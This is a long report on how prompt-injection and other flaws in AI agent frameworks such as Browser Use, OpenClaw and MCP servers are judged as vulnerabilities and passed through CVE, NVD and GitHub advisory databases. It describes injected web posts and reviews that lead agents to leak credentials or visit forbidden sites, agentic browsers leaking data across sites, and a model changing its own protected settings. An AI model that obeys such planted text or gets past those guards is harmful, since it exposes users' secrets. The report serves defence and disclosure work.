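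To demonstrate the credential theft, the researchers gave an agent test login details and asked it to read some posts on GitHub. One post told the agent to send the details to a site the researchers controlled. Mudryi and colleagues blamed several design choices. The framework placed text from web pages at the end of the prompt, where models tend to give text more weight than in the middle. The allowed-domains list was the only defence. The framework's standing instructions didn't warn the model about hostile pages, and developers had no supported way to add an outside security check.

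#### What justified the difference

Mudryi and colleagues do not explain why only one of the flaws had an ID. They tried to disclose their findings to the maintainers, but they describe only one formal report, about the domain check. The entry for the credential theft may therefore be blank because nobody requested an ID, rather than because someone refused one.

The domain-check flaw meets every part of the test. The user set a boundary, someone who wrote a web page could get the agent to cross it, and a small code change fixed the flaw. The same address produces the same mistake each time, so anyone can confirm both the flaw and the fix.

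The credential theft is harder to classify. Browser Use meant its placeholders to keep passwords from the company running the model, which is different from promising to send each password only to its own site. Still, a user who supplies an airline password reasonably expects the agent to use it only with the airline, and the CVE definition covers implicit policies. The project couldn't guarantee that a model would never obey hostile text, but it could tie each password to a site and block the agent from entering it anywhere else, even if the model requested it. On that reasoning, the credential theft deserved an ID too. The record would describe a missing limit on where the framework enters passwords, which is more useful to users than "prompt injection" because a particular release can fix it.

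Browser Use's default settings strengthen this argument. In the code the researchers printed, an empty list of allowed domains permits every site. Their demonstration agent had no list, so repairing the domain check would not have stopped the demonstration. The CVE rules favour treating insecure defaults as vulnerabilities. A maintainer could answer that users who supply passwords without setting the list have ignored an available protection, and the researchers themselves write that the open-source version was not intended for production use as it stood. The maintainer's answer is fair only if the documentation plainly tells users to set the list before they enter a password.

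The scores do not explain the difference, because a CVSS score applies only once someone has decided that there is a flaw, and half a point is a small gap in any case. The two flaws are also worse together, so a maintainer who assesses each report alone can easily underrate both. On an agent with a list of allowed domains, hostile text could take control of the model, and the faulty check could then let the agent leave the permitted sites. At a CVE Program (2026) forum in July, Saeed Abbasi of the security firm Qualys argued that CVE information should show such relationships between flaws better.

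### Three positions on prompt injection

#### A property of the model

The argument for not counting prompt injection as a vulnerability in a framework is that the weakness comes from how language models work, and no patch to the framework can make a model reliably distinguish instructions from data. Every framework that uses the same model has the problem, so a vulnerability ID for one product would give users little information. Accepting every successful injection as a vulnerability would also be impractical, since a reporter can reword the hostile text indefinitely and file each version as a new flaw.

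NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* accepts part of this reasoning. NVIDIA asks whether a model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates security, and whether the problem is specific enough to that model for a CVE ID to help users. Its answer is almost always no. The main exception is a model that someone has deliberately corrupted during training, because users can identify and replace that specific file.

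NVIDIA's argument does not excuse framework maintainers. NVIDIA compares a model to a database that answers a malicious query as designed, where the fault lies with the application that passed the query on without checking it. By the same logic, if a model follows instructions in a hotel review, the framework is at fault for giving the model more power than the situation required. If model developers and framework maintainers blame each other, neither will fix the problem.

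#### A vulnerability when it reaches a dangerous tool

The second position is that an injection should be judged by its result. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an "outcome-oriented" view in which a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether the attacker went through a database or a language model. This fits the CVE rules, which forbid numbering authorities from deciding whether to assign an ID based solely on a product's use of AI.

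The CVE Program has moved towards this view slowly. It formed an AI working group in August 2024. According to *No CVE no problem the dangerous blind spot in AI security*, a post by the security company Zafran, the group initially thought prompt injection could get an ID if it caused a familiar weakness, such as running an attacker's code. Injection that only got past a model's safeguards would not, because it resembled bypassing a detection tool. By October 2025 the group had a draft playbook covering prompt injection, and it told the CVE Board (2025) that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models. Members found it harder to agree on specific cases, and a survey asking them which ones deserved an ID had "surprisingly mixed" results, according to other CVE Board minutes.

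Some companies have already applied the outcome test. GitLab has a CVE record for a flaw that let prompt injection reveal a private issue (an entry in a project's list of tasks and bugs). CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, republishes the record, which lists the affected versions and a score of 6.4. Although the attack used a language model, it resulted in an ordinary leak of private data.

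*Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) looked for more examples among 2,888 public vulnerabilities in open-source AI software. It counted a flaw only if exploiting it required a language model to act, and found 41, or 1.4%. In 20 of these, the software ran code or expressions that a model had generated. Seven involved database queries from a model, and another seven an agent's choice or use of tools. The paper identified an affected version and a fixed version for each of the 41, so maintainers can often fix the consequences of prompt injection without fixing the model.

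The 41 cases were unusually serious, with 51.2% rated critical. They are also a selective sample, because a public record normally exists only when someone has judged the report to be a vulnerability, and the researchers left out cases with too little evidence. The 1.4% figure therefore can't measure how common such flaws are, since it excludes every injection report that a maintainer closed.

#### A design flaw with its own category

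Others see prompt injection as a mistake in the design of agents that can't be explained by a single missing check. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of error that lead to vulnerabilities, has an entry for prompt injection. CIRCL's *CWE-1427*, a copy of that entry, classes it as a subtype of command injection, an older kind of flaw in which a program passes untrusted text to something that runs it.

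The category fits browser agents imperfectly. According to guidance that CIRCL reproduces, a different category may suit indirect prompt injection, in which the hostile text comes from a third-party source such as the hotel review.

Trail of Bits, a security firm, argues in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* that the problem lies in the browsers' design. Its researchers tested several browsers with built-in AI agents and got them to leak private data from one site to another. They compare the results to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, older attacks in which a hostile page runs code inside another site or misuses the visitor's login there. Browser makers spent years building defences that keep sites apart, but an agent that reads every site and acts with all the user's logins can carry data past those defences.

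Trail of Bits proposes extending the browser's separation rule, the same-origin policy, to agents. An agent that had read no web pages could contact any site. After reading one site, it could contact only that site, and after reading two or more it could contact none. Code would enforce the rule even if a hostile page controlled the model. The rule would be very restrictive, because the flight-booking agent could not compare two airlines and then book with one in the same session. Trail of Bits acknowledges that the idea needs more research.

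A separate category is useful for counting these flaws and for finding designs that prevent many of them at once, but it doesn't show a maintainer what to do with a particular report. The outcome test is the best of the three for that, because it is based on what the framework allowed to happen and usually leads to code that someone can change.

### OpenClaw's rules

OpenClaw's policy shows how a maintainer can apply the outcome test and where the test becomes awkward. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* assumes that each gateway, the central program that connects agents to chat apps and devices, serves one person or a team whose members trust each other. Anyone who can message an agent can have it use its tools. OpenClaw closes reports that one team member can read another's conversations, because it never promised to keep those conversations separate. Users who need that separation need to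 run separate gateways.

OpenClaw also closes reports that show only prompt injection. An injection counts as a vulnerability only if it gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach. An earlier version of OpenClaw's policy ruled out prompt injection attacks without this exception. The newer wording is better because it covers hostile messages that defeat a real protection.

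Under the current rules, users should assume that strangers can manipulate the model. They should first restrict who can talk to the agent, then what it can do, and rely on the model's judgement last.

#### An injection that OpenClaw accepted

In May 2026 OpenClaw published an advisory for a flaw through which a model under a stranger's influence could change how the agent ran commands or forwarded credentials. The changes would survive a restart. The framework lets an agent change some of its own settings and is supposed to block changes to sensitive ones. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) attributes the flaw to a list of forbidden settings that developers kept by hand, which fell behind as they added new settings.

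OpenClaw's maintainers rated the flaw as high severity because they do not consider the model a trusted party and saw the block as an explicit boundary between the model and the person in charge. Version 2026.4.23 replaced the list of forbidden settings with a short list of permitted ones, so the framework now rejects any setting the developers overlooked.

The advisory's CVSS ratings give a score of 8.8, the same score that Mudryi and colleagues gave the credential theft in Browser Use. In both cases, hostile text could make a model do harm with a tool it was allowed to use. The clearest difference is that OpenClaw had built and documented a barrier between the model and the settings, whereas Browser Use's only barrier between the model and the passwords was an optional list of sites.

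#### When a project promises too little

This comparison shows a weakness in relying on documented boundaries. A project with few protections has few boundaries to violate, so fewer reports against it will qualify as vulnerabilities. In its usual setup with one trusted user, OpenClaw lets agents run commands on the host machine without approval. Its trust model describes this as an intentional choice and "not a vulnerability by itself". If a hostile email causes such an agent to run a command, there is no approval step to bypass.

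The CVE rules partly support OpenClaw. Under the CVE Program's pilot guidance for researchers using advanced AI, a flaw that appears only in an unsupported installation should not be assigned an ID. This favours closing reports about hostile users on one shared gateway, a setup that OpenClaw expressly does not support. But a default setting is supported almost by definition, and insecure defaults should count as vulnerabilities. Whether it is insecure to have no approval prompts by default is a matter of judgement. Someone who wants an agent to manage a spare computer may be happy without them, but someone who connects it to a work inbox full of messages from strangers probably shouldn't be.

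OpenClaw's own pages are also inconsistent. According to its security programme page, commands are denied by default unless they are on an approved list, and the user is prompted about any others. A user who relied on that page could fairly report the missing prompt as a broken promise. The page also includes the line "Nothing is out of scope" and lists prompt injection as a threat. In context, the line describes which parts of the project the programme covers, but a reporter could easily take it as an invitation to submit the prompt injections that the triage rules reject.

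Projects can avoid many of these arguments by keeping one current list of boundaries and linking to it wherever they discuss security. AI tools that search for flaws can use the list too, as Deana O'Meara of NVIDIA pointed out at the July forum. OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance also has a useful category, "hardening" findings, for behaviour that a maintainer can improve without announcing a vulnerability. For example, if an agent can see quoted text from someone who is not allowed to command it, OpenClaw treats this as something users can tighten through a setting.

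#### Starting local programs through MCP

MCP raises the same problem of intended behaviour. In its local mode, an application uses a command from its settings to start an MCP server as a program on the user's machine. Starting programs is dangerous, but local mode requires it.

*CSAI Is Now Issuing CVEs for MCP Servers* (2026), a blog post by MCPProxy, which makes an MCP product, reports that four OX Security researchers studied this mode from November 2025 to April 2026 and that their work led to ten CVE IDs. The IDs are evidence of flaws in individual products, but they do not establish that launching local programs is itself a vulnerability in the MCP standard.

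Whether running a command counts as a vulnerability reasonably depends on who controls the command. If users enter a command themselves and the application runs it, the application has done what they asked. If a web page, a stranger's message or a downloaded project file can change the command without the user's informed approval, an outsider can run programs on the machine. The maintainers of the product that allowed the change should then fix it, even though the launching mechanism worked as designed.

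### What vendors accept

People who report vulnerabilities often can't find out in advance which rule a company will apply. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, chosen from product lists by the market analyst Gartner. They found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 18% mentioned AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

Where policies did address particular kinds of AI problem, the share that accepted reports varied widely.

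| Kind of problem | Share in scope |
|---|---|
| Harm to a conventional security goal, such as access to private data | 91% |
| Extraction of a model | 90% |
| Inputs designed to make a model misclassify something | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 71% |
| Harmful output | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 17% |

In a pattern that resembles the outcome test, vendors readily accept reports about stolen data or models but mostly reject complaints about what a model writes. OpenAI (2025) similarly limits its CVE policy to technical flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A reporter with an injection that leaks a password should therefore describe the leak first and then the injection.

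The 71% figure is less encouraging than it looks, because most vendors had no stated position. Piao and colleagues classed 46 vendors as proactive because they clarified which AI reports they accept. Another 115 were silent, and 103 were "restrictive", a group that includes vendors that reject AI reports and the 96 that had no reporting channel at all. The study covers companies, so it gives no rate for volunteer-run frameworks or small MCP servers. It also examines only written policies, and vendors may handle actual reports differently.

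After Trail of Bits tested AI browsers and found flaws, the affected vendors declined coordinated disclosure, so the firm published the general flaws and its proposed fixes without naming the products. It does not give the vendors' reasons. They may have regarded the attacks as an unavoidable property of AI models or objected to the terms of disclosure. It is also unclear whether any of the browsers were open source.

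Trail of Bits did not name the browsers it tested, which was a defensible compromise because it believes the flaws affect such browsers broadly. But users could not tell whether their browser was among those tested, or whether a later update had fixed the flaws. Trail of Bits sells security reviews, so it benefits from attention to such problems, but its post explains the attacks in enough detail for other specialists to check the reasoning.

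An outsider can judge a project's approach by comparing its scope rules with the advisories it has published. Rejecting reports that show only prompt injection is reasonable if the project has also published advisories for cases where a manipulated model got past a protection. If the project has broad exclusions and permissive defaults, an empty list of vulnerabilities is poor evidence that the software is safe.

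### Four sample reports

The reports below are invented, but two resemble the Browser Use findings. The decisions follow the CVE definition, which includes implicit promises. A project that follows OpenClaw's rules might close the password report unless it had promised in its documentation to keep each password to its own site.

| Report | Was a promised boundary crossed? | By whom? | Can this project's code repair it? | Decision |
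|---|---|---|---|---|
| The allowed-domains check approves an address that leads to a blocked site | Yes, the user's list of sites | The author of a web page | Yes, by reading addresses correctly | Accept it, fix it privately and request a CVE ID |
| A hotel review persuades the agent to recommend a bad hotel, and the agent does nothing else | No, the framework did not promise good advice | The author of the review, who gained no access | Only in part, for example by labelling text from web pages as untrusted | Close it as a vulnerability, but keep it as a hardening request and tell the model's developer |
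| A hotel review makes the agent type the airline password into another site | Yes, the implied limit on where the password may go | The author of the review | Yes, by tying each password to its site | Accept it even if the attack works only some of the time, and request a CVE ID for the missing limit |
| The application starts a local program from an MCP entry that the user added | No, starting the program is the feature | The user | There is nothing to repair | Close it, but reopen it if an outsider can change the entry without the user's approval |

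## Assigning identifiers and publishing records

Once maintainers have accepted a report as a vulnerability, they need to tell users about it. Few users read a project's security page. Most depend on a scanner, an alert service or an employer's IT department, all of which look up flaws in databases. The record therefore passes through several organisations before it reaches the user, and each can delay it.

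### From advisory to alert

The record usually begins as a draft GitHub advisory in the project's repository. The maintainers describe the flaw, list the affected and fixed versions, choose the CVSS ratings and decide when to publish. If they fix the flaw without publishing an advisory, most users will never learn about it.

The next step is to get a CVE ID, which a maintainer can request from GitHub while preparing the advisory. The finder can request one from MITRE, the US non-profit that runs the CVE Program's secretariat and serves as its numbering authority of last resort. MITRE's *Contacting the CVE Program* offers a request form to both software suppliers and finders. A numbering authority can be slow to respond, or refuse because it doesn't consider the behaviour a vulnerability. If nobody requests a CVE ID, the advisory won't have one.

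A new CVE ID starts as "reserved", with no public details. According to NVD's *CVE FAQs*, the numbering authority then decides when to publish the description and links. Sometimes a project mentions the ID in its advisory before then, and users who look it up find nothing. MITRE has a form for reporting these cases.

Published records pass automatically into the NVD, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST analysts may add a severity score and a list of affected products that scanners can match against installed software. The record is visible without the list, but scanners that rely on the list may miss the flaw.

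Package databases also copy the record. The GitHub Advisory Database is separate from individual projects' security pages, and a GitHub team considers every project's advisories for inclusion. "Reviewed" entries are those the team has checked and matched to a package. GitLab, the Python community and others have their own databases, which they update at their own pace.

In the last step, GitHub's Dependabot service compares the packages that a repository uses with the reviewed advisories and alerts the repository's owner to any match. This works well for a library such as Browser Use but less well for OpenClaw, which *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes as a complete program that people install and run themselves. Someone who has OpenClaw on a laptop has no repository for Dependabot to check, so they may not get an alert even if the record is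 perfect.

### One record over fourteen months

CVE-2025-47241 is the ID for the faulty allowed-domains check in Browser Use. Its early history comes from OpenCVE (2025), a site that logs changes to CVE records, and from copies of two GitHub advisories, CIRCL's *ghsa-x39x-9qw5-ghrf* (2025) and GitLab's *GHSA-f54f-hr32-586f* (2025). Two later copies of the NVD entry, Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025) and CIRCL's *FKIE_CVE-2025-47241* (2025), show how the NVD handled the vulnerability. The Python community's entry is OSV's *PYSEC-2026-300*. Times are in UTC.

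| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 May 2025, about 20:45 | MITRE publishes the record, having reserved the ID the same day |
| 3 May, about 21:00 | MITRE's score of 4.0 ("medium") appears |
| 3 May, 21:15 | The record enters the NVD |
| 3 May | A GitHub advisory with MITRE's description appears |
| 5 May, 15:42 | The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) notes that a demonstration of the attack is public and that the attack is hard to automate |
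| 5 May, 18:25 | GitHub publishes the project's own advisory as reviewed, with ratings that give 9.3 ("critical"), and the earlier advisory becomes a withdrawn duplicate |
| 5 May, 20:54 | The NVD entry, last changed at this time, has the status "Awaiting Analysis" |
| 15 April 2026 | The NVD entry changes again, and a later copy shows it as "Deferred" |
| 17 June 2026 | After another change, the entry is still "Deferred" and has no score from the NVD |
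| 29 June 2026 | The Python advisory database publishes its entry |

MITRE published the record, with a link to the fixed version, on a Saturday evening, and GitHub published a reviewed advisory by Monday evening.

The duplicate probably arose because the ID came from MITRE instead of GitHub. GitHub's database automatically imports new NVD entries, and the duplicate had the same description as MITRE's record. GitHub's staff then reviewed the project's own advisory, which left two entries for one flaw. They withdrew the imported entry but kept its page so that old links would still work. GitLab had copied that entry, and in May 2026 GitLab's page for it still showed a critical flaw.

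#### Why the scores differ

Both sets of CVSS ratings describe a network attack that needs no account and no action by a victim, and that can affect systems beyond Browser Use itself. MITRE rated the attack's complexity as high and its harm as a minor unauthorised change, while GitHub's advisory lists low complexity, a serious exposure of secrets and a slight interruption of service.

When a flaw can affect other systems, version 3.1 of CVSS uses a different impact formula from the one in the earlier OpenClaw example and multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. MITRE's ratings give about 1.44 for impact and 2.22 for exploitability, which add up to 3.66. Multiplying by 1.08 gives 3.95, which rounds up to 4.0. The ratings in GitHub's advisory give about 4.72 for impact and 3.89 for exploitability, for a score of 9.3.

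Most of the gap comes from how MITRE and GitHub rated harm. Matching GitHub's harm ratings alone would have raised MITRE's score to 7.5, while matching only its complexity rating would have raised it to 5.8.

GitHub's advisory is more convincing about the harm than MITRE's ratings, which include no loss of confidential information. An attacker who got past the check could explore services on the user's machine and internal network. But a score of 9.3 is high for a flaw that an attacker can use only after steering the agent to a particular address.

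#### What users saw

Other sites added their own labels. Tenable, which makes vulnerability scanners, rates the flaw "medium" on its page *CVE-2025-47241* (2025). Debian's *CVE-2025-47241* has the note "NOT-FOR-US", which means the Debian operating system does not distribute Browser Use.

| Source | What a user would have seen |
|---|---|
| GitHub and Dependabot | From 5 May 2025, a critical flaw (9.3) and advice to install version 0.1.45 |
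| The CVE list | From 3 May 2025, a medium flaw (4.0) |
| The NVD | MITRE's 4.0 and no score from the NVD's own analysts |
| Tenable | A medium flaw |
| GitLab's page for the duplicate | A critical flaw (9.3) under the heading "Duplicate Advisory" |
| Debian | A note that the flaw does not concern Debian's packages |
| The Python advisory database | Nothing until 29 June 2026, then the same ratings as GitHub's advisory |

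Suppose a company installs critical fixes within a week and medium ones within three months. Its developers would have updated Browser Use in May 2025 if they followed GitHub's severity rating, but could have waited until August if they followed the NVD's. A tool that read only the Python database would have found no entry for almost fourteen months. Anyone running an agent framework should therefore check at least one source that covers its package registry, and not rely on the NVD alone.

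### The NVD no longer analyses everything

The Browser Use record had been in the NVD for 347 days when NIST changed its rules on 15 April 2026. Until then, NIST had aimed to analyse every CVE record. NIST (2026) explained that submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and were nearly a third higher in the first three months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. Its staff analysed almost 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still fell behind. Harold Booth, a computer scientist at NIST, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

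The Hacker News (2026) lists the three kinds of record that NIST now puts first:

- flaws in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue, which lists flaws that attackers have used
- flaws in software that the US federal government uses
- flaws in "critical software" as a 2021 executive order defines it, which includes programs designed to run with elevated privileges.

All other records still appear in the NVD, but NIST doesn't schedule them for analysis. It also moved its backlog of records from before 1 March 2026 into this group. Their status appears as "Not Scheduled" on the website and "Deferred" in the data feed that other sites copy, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*. Users can email NIST to request an analysis, which it will carry out as resources allow.

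NIST has also stopped routinely adding its own score when the numbering authority has already supplied one. MITRE's 4.0 will therefore probably remain the NVD's only score for the Browser Use flaw, although GitHub's reviewed advisory gives a much higher one. The new rule saves NIST duplicate work, but doubtful scores no longer routinely get a second opinion from NIST.

Agent software fits these priorities poorly. Many agent frameworks spread first among developers and hobbyists, so a flaw may affect many people before any federal agency uses the product. A flaw enters the catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities only after attackers have used it. The definition of critical software could cover agents, since they often run with broad access to a computer, but NIST does not seem to interpret it that broadly. NVD's *CVE-2026-12823* describes a flaw in Browserbase Skills, a set of add-ons that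 let AI agents work with web browsers. The affected versions run to late May 2026, after the new rules began, and the NVD has not prioritised the record.

NIST's choice is still reasonable given its staff and the number of submissions. It means maintainers and numbering authorities now have to get the score and the affected versions right themselves, because NVD staff are unlikely to correct mistakes.

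### Advisories that trigger no alert

GitHub's database has a similar bottleneck. GitHub's *Advisory Database now includes an unreviewed advisories section* (2021) explains that users sometimes couldn't find known flaws because the database contained only entries that staff had checked. GitHub began importing the rest automatically from the NVD. To avoid sending people unchecked warnings, it decided that Dependabot would continue to use only reviewed entries, so an unreviewed advisory can be public and searchable without triggering a Dependabot alert.

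Most GitHub advisories are unreviewed. *OpenClaw Advisory Surge Highlights Gaps Between GHSA and CVE Tracking* (Gooding, 2026) cites a study led by researchers at Brazil's Fluminense Federal University, which found that GitHub had reviewed only about 8% of more than 288,000 advisories. It also cites researchers at the University of California, Irvine, who counted over 213,000 unreviewed advisories in April 2024. GitHub was reviewing fewer than six a day, and at that rate would have needed about 95 years to review them all.

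These figures make the problem look worse than it is for agent software, because the imported records cover every kind of product, including routers and commercial programs that developers don't install from a package registry. GitHub reviews only flaws it can match to a package in a supported registry, so most of the backlog would never have produced an alert. Agent frameworks on npm or PyPI are eligible for review, but many small MCP servers may not be, because people copy them directly from a repository and there is no package to match.

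### The dispute over OpenClaw's missing CVE IDs

OpenClaw's advisories tested all of these arrangements in February 2026. Gooding reports that the project published more than 200 GitHub advisories within about three weeks of becoming popular, most of them without CVE IDs. VulnCheck, a numbering authority that also sells vulnerability information, wanted to assign the missing IDs. Its customers had been asking about the flaws.

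VulnCheck first wrote to two OpenClaw maintainers. One did not answer, and the other replied, "GHSA's are fine at this stage, thanks." The company then turned to a CVE Program working group and called "dibs" on 170 advisories. To avoid duplicating work, numbering authorities use this informal signal to tell each other that they intend to assess a flaw and may give it an ID.

MITRE refused the request, saying that dibs applies to a particular vulnerability that meets the programme's criteria and that VulnCheck could not use it to mark a whole supplier as "hot". VulnCheck accepted that a mass request was probably the wrong format, and the working group's issue was closed.

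Despite the refusal, VulnCheck assigned IDs one at a time. Records republished by GCVE (2026), a vulnerability database, show that VulnCheck published an ID for a single OpenClaw flaw on 5 March and updated another OpenClaw record on 23 April. An unofficial tally, *npm openclaw Vulnerabilities*, had reached 401 CVE records for OpenClaw by about June. If that is roughly right, most of the project's advisories eventually got an ID.

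#### Are CVE IDs still needed?

Gooding quotes security specialists on both sides. Josh Bressers of the security company Anchore thought MITRE was being "overly pedantic" when someone had volunteered to do the work. Alexandre Dulaunoy of CIRCL asked why anyone needed a CVE ID for a flaw that already had a documented, public GitHub advisory. He would prefer several sources of equal standing to one central list. Leonardo Lanzi of GARR-CERT, an Italian incident response team, added that a single list is a single point of failure.

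Dulaunoy's position has some support in practice. In February, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security warned people about OpenClaw without waiting for CVE IDs. Its notice linked directly to the project's GitHub advisories, according to a copy at CIRCL.

But many organisations can't yet work this way. Gooding points out that most business security tools use CVE IDs, so they may miss a flaw that has only a GitHub advisory. Bressers agreed that other identifiers may be the future, but he still sees many groups ignore anything without a CVE ID. The NVD contains only CVE records, and CISA adds a flaw to its catalogue of exploited flaws only if it has a CVE ID. An OpenClaw flaw without one could not enter the catalogue or qualify for priority analysis at NIST, even if attackers were using it.

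MITRE was right about its procedure. Someone has to judge each advisory individually, since one fix may cover several reports and some advisories may not describe a vulnerability under the CVE rules. The maintainer's reply is harder to defend. It was understandable, because the project had so many reports to handle and every ID request means more forms and waiting. But without the IDs, users' tools could not detect the flaws. OpenClaw could have requested IDs for its most serious flaws first and let VulnCheck handle the others individually.

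### How many advisories OpenClaw has published

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu counted 470 advisories between 31 January and 15 April 2026 and divided them into three waves. Zhang and colleagues found 602 by 15 May. The daily rates below follow from those totals.

| Period in 2026 | New advisories | Average per day | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
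| 31 January to 16 February | 73 | 4.3 | 73 |
| 17 to 28 February | 150 | 12.5 | 223 |
| 1 March to 15 April | 247 | 5.4 | 470 |
| 16 April to 15 May | 132 | 4.4 | 602 |

The pace of publication peaked in late February, during the VulnCheck dispute, and then fell by almost two-thirds. The decline is consistent with Steinberger's remark that incoming reports had dropped, but it could also mean that maintainers were taking longer to process them.

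Zhang and colleagues recovered the flawed code for 446 of the 602 advisories. Of these, 12 were rated critical, 134 high, 250 medium and 50 low, so about a third were high or critical. The severity labels come from OpenClaw's maintainers and GitHub's reviewers. For another 130 advisories, more than a fifth of the total, the researchers could not recover the code change that fixed the flaw. An outsider who wants to check one of these fixes has to search the project's history for it.

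OpenClaw was previously called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, so a search under one name can miss records filed under another. Jerry Gamblin, a security engineer, used OpenClaw to build a public tracker that follows all three names and compares GitHub's advisories with the CVE list every hour. The tracker also includes advisories on the project's security page that have not yet reached GitHub's main database.

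### Who pays for the CVE Program

The CVE Program depends heavily on the US government, which sponsors it through CISA. MITRE runs the secretariat. In 2025 the government nearly let the funding lapse, then rescued it at the last minute (O'Flaherty, 2026, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*). If the programme had stopped assigning IDs, projects could still have published GitHub advisories, but business tools that recognise only CVE IDs would gradually have stopped picking up new flaws.

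Congress has since considered giving the programme a firmer basis, and in June 2026 supporters planned to write CISA's role into law through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*). By August, officials were warning that rigid rules could prevent the programme from adapting (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). A legal duty to fund the programme would make another last-minute rescue less likely. But the programme began to deal with prompt injection only recently, so a definition of "vulnerability" fixed in law could be out of date within a few years.

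In September, CISA published a white paper on improving the programme. O'Flaherty lists its four areas as governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of CVE records. Specialists were sceptical because the paper did not deal with software identifiers and CISA had not released the baseline figures needed to tell whether quality was improving (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). Identifiers are a problem for agent projects, as OpenClaw's three names show. CISA is also losing experience. In October, DiMolfetta (2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*) reported that Lindsey Cerkovnik, who led the agency's vulnerability response work, had decided to leave after nearly six years there.

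The number of records keeps growing faster than expected. O'Flaherty cites a total of more than 67,000 by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the whole year, but the total had passed 100,000 by 18 November, according to Abdullahi (2026) in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*. Jørgenrud (2026) points out in *Antallet kjente sårbarheter har eksplodert* that this is more than twice the figure for 2025.

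### When a high count is a good sign

A count of vulnerabilities depends on how many flaws the software has, how hard people look for them and how willing the maintainers are to publish them. Administrative changes also affect the count. Zero Day Clock, a site that tracks exploited flaws, attributes part of the rise in CVE records to the CVE programme's decision to let more organisations issue IDs.

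Attacks are a more direct measure of danger. Google's researchers counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Attackers therefore use a tiny share of published flaws, but the number they use is also growing. At the same pace, the 2026 total would be about 210, two-thirds more than in 2025.

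OpenClaw's high count mostly reflects diligence. Part of it came from a coordinated audit, and the project published hundreds of flaws that it could have fixed quietly. About two-thirds of the advisories that Zhang and colleagues could examine were of medium or low severity. According to the unofficial tally of OpenClaw's CVE records, none are in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, but this is weaker evidence than it appears because the catalogue cannot include flaws without a CVE ID.

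Suwansathit and colleagues found that a second wave of advisories arrived while developers were still merging fixes for the first, so users who had just updated soon had to update again. Repeated advisories with the same cause suggest that maintainers are fixing individual flaws rather than the cause.

Whether users can install a fix matters more than the total number of advisories. A project with 600 advisories and a fix for each may be safer than one with no advisories. Researchers told Gamblin that people were mistaking his advisory counts for numbers of unpatched flaws, and he added the fixed versions to his tracker. Someone choosing between two agent frameworks can learn more from how many serious flaws affect the current release, how long each one stayed open after it was reported, and whether attackers have used any of them.

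## Fixing flaws and getting fixes installed

A published record of a flaw doesn't protect anyone until maintainers have released a fixed version and users have installed it. Either group can cause a delay. Attackers may exploit the flaw before a fix is released, or months later if users still haven't installed it.

### Choices after a flaw is confirmed

The quickest repair fixes only the reported case. If a stranger could start an agent through a web address that lacked a login check, a maintainer can add the check there, usually in a few lines and without disrupting existing users. Any other address with the same mistake stays open. A deeper repair changes the design, for example by making the framework refuse every request without a login unless a developer marks the address as public. This also closes flaws that nobody has reported, but it can break working setups, and users who have experienced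 this tend to put off the next update. During an attack, it makes sense to release the narrow fix first and the redesign soon after.

Maintainers also have to decide which versions to repair. A company that built a product on last year's version may be unable to move to the newest one quickly. Copying a fix into an older version, called backporting, helps such users but adds testing for every version the project supports. It is reasonable for a small project to support only its newest release if it tells users so.

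Even the newest release can miss a fix. Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca looked for flaws that maintainers had fixed in the main line of development but not in the latest release. Nisimi reports thousands of results in the interview *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026). The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, because the commit often cited a GitHub advisory, so anyone reading the project's public history could learn about the flaw while users had no fixed release. Nisimi blames the reliance on manual work, since only the maintainers know which versions they still support, and small teams concentrate on features. Some had set up a label to mark changes for copying into releases and then never used it. The total depends on how many projects Nisimi searched, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is, but an outsider can easily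 check for it.

If the flaw comes from a risky setting, a project can change the default or warn users about it. A warning breaks nothing, but it helps only people who read it, and many don't. For example, researchers at the security company Wiz studied LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that passes requests to different companies' models. They found that 294 of 3,074 gateways exposed to the internet accepted an example administrator key, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026). The gateways held the keys to their owners' accounts with AI companies. The share among all users could be lower, because people who expose their gateways to the internet may be less careful than others. Software can avoid this problem without relying on the user by creating a random key during installation.

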